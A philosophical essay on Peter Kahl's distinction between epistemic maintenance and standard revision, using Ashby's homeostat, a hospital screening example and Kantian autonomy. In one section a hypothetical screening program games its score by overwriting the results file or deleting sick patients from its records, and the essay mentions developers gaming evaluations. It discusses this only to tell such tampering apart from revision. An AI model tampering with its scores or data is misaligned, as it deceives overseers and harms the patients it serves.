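# Epistemic Maintenance and Agency: Working Within Inherited Standards and Revising Them

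## What is the difference between keeping to a standard and revising it?

A system performs epistemic maintenance when it learns and corrects its errors without changing the standards that determine what counts as an error. The term comes from Peter Kahl, whose 2026 article on the subject starts with a philosopher watching a duck groom its feathers. The puzzle is whether the grooming expresses agency or is only biological upkeep. Kahl thinks the same puzzle recurs in institutions and computers, where learning and optimisation are just as common and people are quicker to speak of agency.

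A duck preening its feathers is keeping to a standard, and it can do so intelligently. It works at a feather that is out of place until it lies flat, and goes back if it springs up again. It may also learn which bank of the pond is sheltered from the wind. All of this is upkeep, because the duck succeeds when its feathers are in order and fails when they aren't, and nothing it does bears on whether orderly feathers are the right goal. If a fox appears and the duck stops preening, that is still upkeep, since a more urgent need has only interrupted the first, which is unchanged when the fox has gone. A duck that found a quicker way to oil its tail would be better at upkeep, but it still wouldn't be revising the standard.

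On Kahl's account, the preening would be more than that only if the duck could rebuild the standard when the standard itself caused trouble. A man combing his hair before work can do this. He might conclude that his office demands neatness to keep junior staff nervous, and stop caring whether his parting is straight.

### The terms

A *standard* determines what counts as success or error for a given system. It may be a need such as warmth, a social norm, a rule of evidence, or the formula engineers use to score a program's outputs. If a birdwatcher thinks a morning is good when it adds species to her list, the length of the list is her standard. It is also an *inherited standard*, meaning one she did not set, because she learned it from her father, who counted species when he took her birdwatching when she was a child. Standards can be inherited through upbringing, institutions and designers,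 not only through evolution.

*Learning* here means a change in what a system expects or does as a result of experience. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton define it more narrowly in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), as the capacity to detect whether an outcome accords with expectations and to revise the expectations accordingly. On that definition, what changes is the expectation. The birdwatcher hears what she takes for a willow warbler, sees a chiffchaff, and next spring can tell the two songs apart, but her idea of a good morning has not changed. *Optimisation* is the search for whatever scores best by a standard, as when she tries different routes and starting times until she finds the walk that yields the most species.

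*Epistemic maintenance* is learning and correcting errors so that behaviour stays within inherited standards. A birdwatcher does this when she checks the doubtful entries in her notebook against recordings and strikes out two of them. This is careful, honest work, but it corrects her list without changing the standard she judges it by. *Standard revision* is a change that a system itself makes to a standard in response to evidence or reasons against that standard. The birdwatcher does this when she joins a crowd around a hedge, watches them repeatedly flush an exhausted migrant bird from cover, decides that the length of a list is a bad measure of a morning's birdwatching, and stops counting.

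If she had merely grown bored with lists, her standard would have changed, but not because of any reason against it. If her club had abolished lists, the change would not have been hers. Even in the case as described, someone could say that she had cared about birds all along and that the list was only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a further aim, which a person can replace without changing the aim. It is hard to think of an everyday example of revision that clearly avoids this objection.

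### What "agent" means

Kahl's central claim is that learning and optimisation alone do not constitute agency. Whether this is true depends on which of several senses of "agency" he intends. It looks false in the sense biologists use when they call the duck an agent, or engineers use when they apply the word to software.

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings. Nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches qualify because each is disposed to respond to a stimulus in one of a fixed set of ways, though Chai and Railton remark that we do not credit such things with much agency.

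A more demanding use of "agent" covers only things that pursue goals. Chai and Railton analyse this into seven capacities: representing the environment and one's own state, having goals, attaching expected values to the available behaviours, choosing among them, planning, learning from mismatches, and doing all of it more or less free of outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so a system has a profile of capacities rather than a rank on a single scale. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a spot on the reef to anchor itself. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on as dust builds up. The duck easily counts as an agent in this sense, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents to some degree, as long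 as we remember their limits.

Acting for reasons is different again, because it involves taking something to count in favour of the action. A woman who shuts the window because her papers are blowing about takes the draught as a reason to shut it, and if she found that the draught came from the door, she would see that she no longer had that reason. We can explain why the larva swims toward light, but it would be odd to say that the larva takes the light to count in favour of swimming. Philosophers disagree about whether ducks and dogs act for reasons.

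A being is answerable for what it does if others can properly ask it to justify itself and hold a bad answer against it. A three-year-old who hides her brother's shoe so that he cannot leave has acted for a good reason, but few parents would hold her answerable as they would an adult.

The distinction between maintenance and revision concerns answerability for how one forms and judges beliefs. In the duck article, Kahl says that epistemic responsibility arises only where agents take part in determining the standards that govern their cognition. He is more explicit in a companion paper on "agentic" AI. There he accepts the adjective as an engineer's label for software that carries out tasks by itself, and rejects only the inference from that label to agency in the sense relevant to "responsibility, authority, and governance". So his account still allows the duck or the vacuum cleaner to be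 called a goal-directed agent.

Even once the terms are clear, there is disagreement about whether the power to change one's goals comes in degrees. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans, whereas natural agents also form and modify their end goals. They explain the difference by flexibility, since an agent adapts less well to changing circumstances when more of its responses are wired in. On this view, the power to change one's goals is one more ability that a creature may have more or less of. Kahl treats it as a threshold. He also claims that graded theories of agency presuppose, but do not supply, a single seat of evaluative authority that holds together across incompatible futures.

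There is a further gap between the two views, because modifying an end goal is not enough to revise a standard. A duck pursues different goals in spring and autumn, but this change need not involve any reason against the spring goals.

Humans, like ducks, often keep to a standard without revising it. In *Episodic Agency and the Epistemic Conditions of Responsibility*, Kahl (2026) argues that most human action follows inherited norms and roles without anyone authoring it in a strong sense. On his account, agency matters only when those norms and roles no longer fit and people have to take ownership of the terms on which they act. On most mornings, then, the man combing his hair is also doing upkeep. This is hard to reconcile with the duck article, which defines "generative epistemic agents" by a *capacity* to reconstruct their standards, because *Episodic Agency* argues against treating agency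 as a standing capacity. One could say that the capacity is always present but rarely exercised, but the man would then be an agent every morning, even when he does only what a duck could do.

### Second loops

The idea that learning can involve more than correcting errors by a fixed rule is much older than Kahl's papers. In the 1970s, the American organisational theorist Chris Argyris introduced a version of it called *double-loop learning*. In single-loop learning, a person or organisation detects and corrects an error but keeps the goals and rules that made it an error. In double-loop learning, the error also leads people to question their goals, rules and assumptions, which they may then change.

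Argyris's 1991 article "Teaching Smart People How to Learn" illustrates the difference with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 69°F (about 21°C) runs a single loop of measuring, comparing and switching. A thermostat that could ask why it was set to 69°F, and explore whether another temperature might heat the room more economically, would be engaged in double-loop learning.

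Argyris's thermostat also shows how a second loop can fall short of standard revision. In the first loop 69°F is the standard, but in the second it is only a proxy. The second loop is an inquiry into which temperature best serves the goal of heating the room at low cost, and that goal, which the owner set, is never in question. Argyris's general definition is wider and covers goals and norms as well as decision rules, so some double-loop learning will be standard revision, but some plainly will not. In a 2019 article in the *Naval War College Review*, Geoffrey Sloan offers as a case of double-loop learning the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, a Royal Navy team that developed and updated anti-submarine doctrine between 1942 and 1945 as new equipment arrived. Sloan counts standards and goals among the things that changed. Much of what had passed for correct practice did change, but the goal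 was still to get merchant ships safely across the Atlantic, as it had been before 1942.

Richard Cyert and James March had described a similar arrangement in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). A firm changes its behaviour in response to short-run feedback, following fairly well-defined rules. It changes those rules in response to longer-run feedback, following more general rules, "and so on". But every loop that changes rules needs some rule for changing them, so adding a loop moves the fixed rule up a level without removing it.

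W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, had already built a machine in which one can watch this happen. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he tries to explain how a nervous system made of parts that obey ordinary physical law could come to behave adaptively. One of his examples is a kitten that may paw at a fire at first but later settles at a comfortable distance. Ashby starts from *essential variables*, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within certain limits if the animal is to live, and he counts behaviour as adaptive when it keeps them within those limits.

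An *ultrastable* system, as he called it, does this with two feedback loops. The first runs all the time between the system and its surroundings, as when the kitten draws back from the heat. The system's internal settings determine how it reacts in this loop. The second loop acts only when an essential variable crosses one of its limits. It then keeps changing the settings until the variable is back within its limits, and the settings then stay as they are.

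Ashby's demonstration machine, the homeostat, had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet whose swing affected the currents reaching the others. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch moved to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, a push that used to steady a magnet now drove it away. The magnets would swing out of range and the switches would step through their positions until the machine came to rest in a new arrangement that held all four magnets near the centre.

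The homeostat corrected errors, and when its way of correcting them failed, it found another. But the limits on the magnets' swing never changed, so it differs from Argyris's second thermostat even though both have two loops. Those limits determined when the second loop started and stopped, and no switch position could alter them. Ashby had chosen them when he built the machine, as evolution had chosen the kitten's. In a system like this, failure can only be evidence against the current settings. Suppose Ashby had added a third loop that widened the limits at random whenever the search went on too long. The machine would have settled more often, and its standard would have changed, but the only reason for the change would have been that the old limits were hard to meet, as when a student halves the pass mark after failing.

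A second or even a third loop is therefore not enough for standard revision. It also depends on what each loop can change and what determines whether the change succeeded. In *Epistemic Generativity* (2026), Kahl tries to make this precise with a formal criterion based on whether a system can operate on its own evaluative function in response to evidence. In a paper on what he calls the Duck Criterion, he holds that a system without this ability remains a maintenance system, however complex its behaviour.

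### Where the terms come from

"Epistemic maintenance", in this sense, is a recent coinage by one author, Kahl. Abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, describe him as an independent researcher who came to legal research from engineering in Silicon Valley. He issues his papers mostly as preprints through Lex Et Ratio Ltd., and PhilPeople lists more than a dozen of these from 2026 alone. One of them, *Answerable Knowledge*, applies the term to the routine work of research organisations. None of the papers that set out the maintenance distinction appears to have been published in a journal, although PhilPeople lists the companion paper on agentic AI as forthcoming in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The distinction therefore has to be judged on the arguments for it, because it has no record of peer review or wide use. Kahl's other term, "generative epistemic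 agent", can mislead because it has nothing to do with generative AI, which the duck article classes as generative only in a procedural sense.

Kahl draws on a large literature about the question behind the labels. The duck article draws on Kant's view of the authorship of norms. *Episodic Agency* cites John Dewey's *Logic* (1938), which holds that the rules of inquiry come from inquiry and can be corrected by it. It also cites Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which holds that persons are special because they want to have, or to be free of, certain desires.

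Catherine Elgin's *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) gives some reason to question the contrast between keeping to a standard and revising it. According to New Books Network's summary, individuals learn to correct themselves by standards that their community endorses, and in turn add to the common stock through their own *epistemic agency*, their agency in forming and changing beliefs and ways of judging evidence. Elgin thinks this dependence on the community and individual autonomy reinforce each other. If she is right, keeping to standards may be part of how people become able to revise anything. The birdwatcher, for example, knew what an exhausted migrating bird looks like, and how a crowd affects it, because she had spent years keeping her father's kind of list.

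## What must a system do to count as revising its standards?

The birdwatcher who stopped counting species changed her standard because of what she saw at the hedge. Kahl tries to define what she did in terms that would also fit a hospital or a computer program. His definitions are abstract, so a numerical example comes first.

### A screening test and its score

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 10 of them have. A program decides which patients to flag for further examination, and the hospital's engineers score it by accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly. If the program calls everyone healthy, it is right about 990 people and scores 99%, but it finds nobody who is ill. A blood test that finds 9 of the 10 but raises 40 false alarms makes 41 mistakes, so it scores 95.9%, and by this measure the hospital should drop it.

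Other scoring rules give different rankings.

| Scoring rule | Flag nobody | Use the blood test | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 95.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of sick patients found | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of healthy patients cleared | 100% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Cost, if one missed patient counts as five false alarms (lower is better) | 50 | 45 | 990 |

Only the last of these rules favours the blood test. Someone can see that a standard is bad without knowing what should replace it. If they gave up accuracy and scored the program by the share of sick patients it found, they would end up with a program that flags all 1,000 people, which is no use either.

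If the program can learn, it estimates each patient's risk from past records, flags everyone above a cut-off, and sets the cut-off wherever accuracy is highest. Flagging a group raises accuracy only if more than half of its members are sick, because flagging a sick patient corrects a mistake and flagging a healthy one creates one. Of the 49 people who test positive, 9 are sick, so flagging them all gains 9 correct answers and loses 40. The program therefore raises its cut-off. If its records let it pick out 4 people of whom 3 are sick, it will flag those 4 and reach 99.2% accuracy, a real improvement that gets three patients treated. If it can find no such group, it will flag nobody. More data will improve its estimates, but no amount of data will make it flag a patient who is probably healthy in order to avoid missing one who is sick.

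This program counts the ten missed patients as ten errors, each as bad as a false alarm. To treat them as evidence against accuracy itself, someone would have to judge it absurd that flagging nobody beats the blood test, and conclude that the measure is at fault. That conclusion does not follow from the numbers alone. One person could reason that accuracy is the right measure, so the hospital should flag nobody. Another could reason that the hospital obviously should flag some patients, so accuracy is the wrong measure. Only the second person is revising a standard, and a sceptic will ask whether that "obviously" rests on a higher standard that stays fixed.

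### Kahl's threshold

Kahl writes L for a system's evaluative function, which scores policies, and Π for the range of policies it scores. A policy is a rule for what to do in each case, such as "flag nobody" or "flag everyone who tests positive". In the hospital example, L is accuracy, so L(flag nobody) = 0.990 and L(flag everyone who tests positive) = 0.959. Optimising means searching Π for the policy with the highest L.

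Kahl then writes O(S) for the domain of operation of a system S, which is roughly whatever S can work on. The screening program can work on its risk estimates and its cut-off but not on the rule that scores it, so L ∉ O(S). Kahl thinks this is true of contemporary AI systems in general. A system crosses his threshold when it can operate on its own evaluative function, so that L ∈ O(S). The operation must also be endogenous, or come from within the system, and respond to evidence. He describes the definition as minimal and meant only for classifying systems. It leaves open whether a system that crosses the threshold will revise its standards wisely.

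Kahl's paper on the Duck Criterion addresses the same subject with a pair, ℰ = (Ω(L), ℛ(L)), which it calls a system's *evaluative structure*. Ω(L) specifies where the standards come from, and ℛ(L) specifies the conditions under which they may be revised. The screening program's standard, accuracy, came from the engineers and changes when they decide to change it. The birdwatcher got her list from her father, but she could give it up herself.

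Only revision matters for Kahl's threshold, not where the standard came from. The birdwatcher inherited her standard as fully as the program did, yet she crosses the threshold. If the test required people to have invented their standards, almost no one would count as an agent, because nearly everyone gets nearly all their standards from somebody else.

Poor performance does not by itself give a system evidence against its standard. When a system does badly on cases unlike those it learned from, engineers call this *out-of-distribution failure*. Kahl argues that such a failure is only a deviation under L, not evidence against L, unless the system can revise L from within. If the hospital moves its program to a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, flagging nobody scores only 70%. The program retrains, finds many groups in which more than half the patients are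 sick, and starts flagging them. Its accuracy falls and then recovers, but nothing in this process tests whether accuracy is the right standard. At the original hospital, the case against accuracy arose while the program scored 99%.

This also causes difficulty for Kahl's claim that generative systems can revise their standards under "evaluative breakdown". If a breakdown is a collapse in the score, the original hospital never has one. If a breakdown happens when the score stops tracking what it was supposed to be good for, something other than the score has to detect it, and the formal definition leaves open what that could be.

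Evidence that one's own judgement is unreliable is not by itself evidence against a standard, either. Philosophers call it *higher-order evidence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence bearing on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation. In the usual example, a pilot in a small unpressurised plane learns that thin air may have muddled her thinking, which gives her reason to distrust a sum she has just done. She doubts whether she followed the rules of arithmetic, not the rules themselves. Similarly, a faulty sensor could lead the screening program to lower its confidence in its own risk estimates while it still aimed at accuracy.

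### The Duck Criterion

Kahl presents the Duck Criterion as a constraint on inference. If a system cannot revise its standards, we should not conclude from its behaviour that it is more than a maintenance system, however well it adapts. The proverbial duck test instead permits an inference, that something is a duck if it looks, swims and quacks like one.

If a maintenance system is by definition one that cannot revise its standards, then complex behaviour won't turn it into something else. The more substantive claim is that complex behaviour is poor evidence of an ability to revise standards. Two hospitals might both use the blood test today, one because its board reasoned that accuracy was the wrong standard and the other because its software came with that setting. A visitor who watched them for a week could not tell which was which.

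An observer who watched a system for ten years might be able to tell whether it revises its standards, because a history of changing standards after the right sort of trouble is also behaviour. The Duck Criterion should therefore discourage "I know it when I see it" judgements about clever machines, but it gives no reason to stop collecting behavioural evidence about revision.

Kahl also distinguishes procedural, epistemic and institutional generativity. His example of the procedural form is "generative AI", which produces new text and images. A system can produce novel output, combine parts skilfully and work at large scale while L stays fixed. A screening program that invented a thousand new blood tests and kept the most accurate would be generative only in the procedural sense. Epistemic generativity is the power to rebuild the standards themselves. Institutional generativity is presumably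 an organisation's power to do the same, as when a medical association rewrites its definition of an acceptable screening programme.

The duck article also sorts epistemic systems along two structural axes, which give four configurations with different implications for governance. One such grid, not necessarily Kahl's, crosses the source of a standard with whether the system can revise it. The duck and the birdwatcher both inherited their standards, but only the birdwatcher can revise hers. A club that wrote its own rules may also be able to amend them. A program that chose its own scoring rule when first switched on, and then locked the file, would have set its own standard but be as unable to revise it as the duck is.

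### Changes that are not revision

Most changes in a learning system are to its *parameters*, the numbers that affect how it behaves, such as the cut-off. A large program may have billions of them, and training can alter every one while accuracy remains the measure. But scoring rules also contain numbers. In the last row of the table, a missed patient counts as five false alarms, and changing the five changes the standard. Changing a number therefore revises the standard if the number helps determine how well the program has done, but not if it only helps determine what the program does.

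Some edits to a scoring rule, such as doubling every score or counting mistakes and looking for the lowest total, leave its ranking of policies unchanged. Under a literal reading of L ∈ O(S), a program might qualify as revising its standards just because it can double its own scores in response to evidence. It seems reasonable to require that a revision change the order of at least two policies.

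Replacing a proxy is much harder to distinguish from revision. Suppose the hospital's board always wanted to find sick people while doctors could still treat them, and adopted accuracy as a convenient measure of success. When the board drops accuracy, it is correcting an instrument. People who evaluate AI systems do this constantly, and Gasser et al. (2026) call it "instrument replacement". When AI models start getting top marks on a benchmark, a standardised test, evaluators build a better one, and when developers game an evaluation, evaluators tighten the protocol. Gasser et al. object that this treats each failure as a local technical problem, when it may be a sign of something wrong in the wider system. They want overseers to notice when their tests no longer measure what they should, and to change how oversight works in response. This is more ambitious, but the proposal doesn't require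 anyone to reconsider what the tests should measure.

The same edit can therefore be a change of proxy for one system and a change of standard for another. The board used accuracy as a proxy for a further aim. The program has no further aim, so dropping accuracy would change its only standard, but it is hard to see how ten missed patients could give it a reason to do that. The board does have a reason, but that reason makes its change look like a better way of pursuing an old goal. Clean cases of revision are rare because the system must have a reason to change its standard without merely finding a better way to pursue an old goal.

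A hardware fault might cause drift by making the program count a missed patient as equal to five false alarms instead of one. The program would then start using the blood test, and patients would benefit as much as if a careful committee had chosen the new weight. The change would still be drift, because nothing about the patients caused it. People's standards drift too, as when a doctor grows more relaxed about false alarms over twenty years without ever thinking about it.

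A program can also tamper with its score. It might write "100%" into the file where the engineers keep its results, or delete the 10 sick patients from the records, so that flagging nobody is correct for all 990 who remain. This leaves the standard unchanged, though it can look like a system taking charge of its own evaluation. The program has done no better if the standard was the true share of patients it classifies correctly, and very well if the standard was the number in the file. Either way, it is still searching for a high score, but over a wider range of policies than the engineers had in mind. Revision tends to look worse by the old measure, as when a hospital adopts the blood test and its accuracy falls by about three points.

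Lastly, the engineers may hear about the ten missed patients and rewrite the scoring rule. This change responds to evidence, but it is not endogenous, because the engineers responded rather than the program. An endogenous change can still have outside influences, or nobody could revise a standard by listening to an argument. Suppose another birdwatcher had explained what the crowd was doing to the exhausted bird, and the woman with the list had seen the point and stopped counting. The revision would still have been hers, because the explanation changed her standard only through her own judgement of it. The engineers' edit, however, bypasses whatever judgement the program has.

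### Where the system ends

Some cases are in between. The program might detect that its misses are concentrated among the sick, propose giving them more weight, and wait for an engineer to click "approve". The program alone has not revised its standard, but if we count the program and the engineer as one system, that system has.

Whether a system meets Kahl's threshold can depend on what we count as the system S, even if nothing in the hospital changes. Accuracy lies outside the domain of operation if S is the program, but inside it if S is the hospital, including the board and the engineers. Similarly, Ashby's homeostat could not change the limits on its magnets, but the homeostat and Ashby together could. S can also be smaller than a person. If one part of a person's brain works out plans and another part determines which outcomes are worth having, then the planning part alone is a maintenance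 system, and every agent contains one.

The most promising way to draw the system's boundary is probably to look for the smallest system that contains both the standard and whatever weighs evidence against it. In the hospital, that might be the board and the people who report to it. This won't settle every case, but it stops us from crediting either the program or the whole health service with what the board did. Drawing the boundary around whoever is responsible for the outcome would be circular, because Kahl wants control over standards to determine responsibility. Physical boundaries aren't much better, because whether the program passes should not depend on whether the supplier keeps the scoring software on its own servers or on a machine in the hospital basement.

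Sometimes nobody set the standard, even within a wider boundary. Kahl discusses infrastructures that have authority although nobody can identify who set their governing standards. The hospital may use accuracy because its supplier does, the supplier because a well-known competition did, and the competition's organisers because everybody reported accuracy at the time. Each could have used a different measure, but possibly none of them ever made a choice.

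Being able to change a standard is different from having the authority to change it. In a paper written for company boards and their lawyers, Kahl asks who determines the standards for an AI system's outputs and who has the authority to revise them. Either ability or authority can exist without the other. A junior doctor may see that accuracy is the wrong measure but have no say in the matter. A program may have write access to the file that holds its scoring rule because a technician was careless, yet have no authority over the rule. A classification of systems by what they can do should count the doctor's insight and ignore her rank, but her rank will matter a great deal to a board deciding whom to hold to account. The phrase "the conditions under which those standards may be revised" can refer to ability or authority, since "may" can mean either possibility or permission.

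### What a system could do "in principle"

Kahl contrasts systems that optimise under a fixed evaluative structure with those that are capable "in principle" of operating on it. "In principle" has to refer to what the system can do as it is now, with the program it is running. Otherwise almost everything would qualify, since even an ordinary laptop could run a program that revises its own standards if someone wrote one.

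Suppose, then, that a system passes if its present design includes some operation on L, even one it never performs. This fits the phrase "domain of operation", and it allows for the man who combs his hair every morning without thinking about why. But it also admits a man who has such an operation but is so sure of his standards that no evidence he could meet would trigger it. A stricter reading would require that some evidence, of a kind the system might really come across, would lead it to revise. That man would then fail, as would a fair number of ordinary people with respect to some of their standards. The stricter reading seems closer to what "responsive to evidence" ought to mean, but it lets a system pass for one standard and fail for another, which fits poorly with a sharp division of systems into two kinds. Neither reading removes the conflict with Kahl's *Episodic Agency*, since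 both describe a standing ability.

Kahl's notion of *second-order rational inattention* extends an idea from economics from choosing actions to choosing standards. Economists use "rational inattention" for the idea that attention takes effort, so it can be sensible to leave some information unread. This is part of the broader idea of bounded rationality, that people choose with limited time and knowledge. Even a system that has access to its standards has limited resources, so it will effectively consider a narrower range of alternatives than is open to it.

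In the hospital example, suppose the board agrees that missed patients deserve more weight, has one afternoon for the question, and tries counting each missed patient as two false alarms. The total penalty is then 20 for flagging nobody and 42 for the blood test, so the board concludes that the weighting makes no practical difference. It changes nothing, even though it had the power to revise the standard and took the evidence against it seriously. The blood test has the lower penalty only when a missed patient counts for more than about 4.4 false alarms, because it finds 9 extra patients but produces 40 false alarms.

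### A program that edits itself

A simple program can seem to meet every condition in Kahl's definition. The screening program could assign a weight to missed patients, starting at 1, and choose between flagging nobody and using the blood test by picking the policy with the lower total penalty. Another instruction could increase the weight by 1 if the program missed more than five sick patients last month.

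Suppose that 1,000 new patients arrive every month, 10 of them sick. In the first month, flagging nobody has a penalty of 10 and the blood test has a penalty of 41, so the program flags nobody and misses all 10 sick patients. It then raises the weight on missed patients to 2, which makes the penalties 20 and 42. They are 30 and 43 at a weight of 3, and 40 and 44 at a weight of 4, so the program still flags nobody. In the fifth month, the weight is 5 and the penalties are 50 and 45, so the program switches to the blood test. It misses one patient that month and does not change the weight again.

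The program has changed its own scoring rule in response to the missed patients, and the new rule ranks the two policies differently. The program has also done better than the board did in an afternoon. If this is enough for epistemic generativity, the threshold is very low, and a competent student could get a machine to meet it in a morning.

The obvious reply is that the program's real standard was always the instruction to keep missed patients to five a month or fewer, not the weight. A programmer wrote that instruction, and the program cannot change it. On this view, the weight is like the switch positions in Ashby's homeostat, and the limit of five is like the limits on the magnets' swing. That seems right about the program, but the same argument may also apply to people. Whenever somebody revises a standard for a reason, a critic can say that whatever made it a reason was the real standard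 all along. Letting the program change the limit would not help much, since it would need another instruction telling it when to do so.

A better reply is that responding to evidence takes more than being changed by it. Suppose the program instead *halves* the weight on missed patients whenever it misses more than five. After a month of missing everybody, it treats a missed patient as half as bad as a false alarm, then a quarter as bad, and it never flags anybody. This version responds to missed patients as reliably as the original. If "evidence-responsive" means only that certain events cause certain changes, both versions qualify, even though this one gives missed patients less weight because it missed ten of them. To exclude it, the condition must require that the evidence count against the standard and that the system change the standard because it does.

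The well-behaved version does not obviously meet this stronger condition either. It moves the weight in the right direction because the programmer understood how missed patients bear on the purpose of screening, and the program would have run just as well with the instruction reversed. A board member who heard the proposal to halve the weight could object and explain why it was perverse. She too learned from other people that untreated illness is bad, so the origin of her standard does not distinguish her from the program. If the difference is that she can take the missed patients as a *reason* to change the rule, then Kahl's definition needs an account of what it is to take something as a reason, which L ∈ O(S) does not supply.

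## Why might agency depend on authorship of one's standards?

The board member who objects to halving the weight takes the missed patients as a reason to change the rule. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would explain this by saying that a consideration becomes a reason for someone when she accepts it under a principle that is in some sense her own. If they are right, acting for reasons already involves a kind of authorship. It is less clear whether it also involves the power to change one's standards, and few of these philosophers argue directly that it does.

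### Kant's self-given law

Kant called this kind of authorship *autonomy*, from the Greek words for "self" and "law". He argued that a will makes things happen, and that whatever makes things happen does so by some law or principle, since a will that followed none would be choosing for no reason. He also held that nothing outside a free will determines it, so a free will must give itself a principle.

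Christine Korsgaard (1992) points out in *The Sources of Normativity* that this raises a difficulty. Until the will has a principle, it has no reasons, so it seems to have no reason to adopt one principle over another. On her reading, Kant answers that the principle only has to be a law, whatever its content. His *categorical imperative* requires only this too, since it tells people to act only on maxims, or personal policies, that they could will as laws. Korsgaard illustrates this with Plato's case of a borrowed weapon. One man keeps the weapon because he wants it, and another because its owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. Both do the same thing, but only the second man could will his policy as a law.

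The premise about freedom is stronger than it looks, because Kant counts even a person's own desires, such as thirst, as outside her will. Thirst alone doesn't make a thinking person drink. She also has to accept it as a reason to drink, and she may not if she has to fast before an operation.

According to Allen Wood's *Autonomy as the Ground of Morality* (1999), Kantian ethics rests on the idea that the moral law binds a person only because it comes from her own will. But Kant also thinks that all rational beings are subject to the same moral law and that none of them can amend it. Each is like a student who works through the proof that there is no largest prime number. She can call the conclusion her own because she followed the steps, but she could not have reached a different one. Kahl can therefore take the idea of authorship from Kant, but he needs another source for the idea of revision.

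### From willing to believing

Kahl's claims are mainly about how people form and judge beliefs. Kant's argument seems to apply less well to beliefs, because nobody can choose to believe that it is raining. In *Kant on Epistemic Autonomy*, Alix Cohen accepts that people have no direct control over their beliefs, but argues that they have indirect control because they control their *epistemic maxims*. These are policies for forming beliefs, such as proportioning belief to evidence.

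On Cohen's account, an epistemic maxim is autonomous when it is grounded in the thinker's own reason, understanding or judgement, so that everyone else could adopt it too. Kant calls a maxim without this grounding a prejudice. Cohen's examples are policies of believing what one wishes were true, what one has always believed, or what one's parents believe. The birdwatcher who took over her father's list began with a similar policy, though hers was about what makes a good morning rather than what to believe.

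Cohen tests her view on a patient in whose brain a scientist has implanted the maxim "think for myself". Cohen thinks the patient still lacks some of the autonomy she needs, even though she now forms her beliefs by a good policy, because she follows the maxim blindly, with no insight into what makes it good. Nobody else can gain that insight for her, just as nobody else can go through a mathematical proof for her.

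Cohen contrasts the patient with someone who accepts a Truth Fairy's offer of many true beliefs in exchange for believing one arbitrary claim. The patient still forms beliefs, though on the scientist's authority. Cohen thinks the person who accepts the fairy's offer has given up believing altogether and produces truths as a mechanical spit turns meat. This judgment seems too harsh, unless the bargain also forbids her to check the beliefs she receives.

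Most upbringings, like the brain scientist's operation, instil maxims that a person did not give herself. Parents may drill into a child the good maxim that she should check a rumour before she repeats it. If she later sees why checking matters, the maxim becomes her own, even though its wording stays the same. The scientist's patient could presumably make her maxim her own in the same way. So self-legislation, as Cohen explains it, depends on insight into a standard, not on having invented it. But insight into a good maxim is a reason to keep it, so Cohen's argument, like Kant's, gives no special importance to changing one's standards.

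### Instinct and self-government

Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, starts her argument from a difference between human minds and those of other animals. She suggests that an animal perceives things as already calling for a response. It sees food as something to eat and a predator as something to avoid. She reasons that perception would have been no use to the simple creatures in which it first evolved if it had only given them information, because they could not have worked out what to do with it.

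On the account of animal action in Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, an animal's instincts supply the principles on which it acts. Kohler (2021), explaining this account, adds that the animal need not know about these standards, even though they guide its movements and determine whether those movements succeed. On this account, a duck that stops preening when it sees a fox is acting, and it has a weak form of autonomy because the instincts that govern it are its own.

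The duck lacks *normative self-government*, which Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, defines as the capacity to be motivated to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. Her argument does not assume that animals are stupid. She grants that many of them learn much of their know-how, that some make tools, and that some have local traditions. Inventing a new tool would show that a crow was ingenious, but not that it could ask whether it ought to be using tools.

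A woman who meets a fierce dog wants to run, as the duck wants to flee the fox. But she can also notice that the sight of the dog is what is making her want to run. Korsgaard calls the gap that this opens between a prompting and the response to it *reflective distance*, and she builds an argument on it:

1. A self-conscious being is aware of her impulses to believe and to act, and of what prompts them.
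2. When she attends to an impulse, it stops moving her automatically, and she has to decide whether it gives her a reason.
3. She can decide this only by some principle.
4. If she accepts the principle merely because something else tells her to, she can ask why she should listen to that.
5. So her questions can end only with a principle that she identifies with.

In the second step, Korsgaard claims only that a mind cannot commit itself without a reason *as long as it reflects*. This allows for people doing some things without deliberating. A man who combs his hair without thinking is not a counterexample, because he could have stopped to ask why he was doing it.

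Korsgaard explains the last step through *practical identity*, which she defines as "a description under which you value yourself". Someone may value herself as a mother, a Catholic or a psychiatrist, and each description gives her reasons to act. If she values herself as a psychiatrist, she will keep her patients' secrets without first consulting a theory of duty. She may still let one slip at a dinner party, because reflection has authority over people but does not always control what they do. Korsgaard sees a sign of this authority in the guilt and regret people feel when they don't do what they have concluded they should.

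*Self-Constitution* derives similar conclusions from the nature of action. The *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* summarises its account of acting as making oneself the cause of some end. So a person must take suitable means to her end, and her behaviour must come from her and not just from forces within her. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* takes an example from Korsgaard, in which Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma* fails to act autonomously because she lets Emma Woodhouse guide her. Harriet can reflect as well as anybody, but she defers to Emma about the results.

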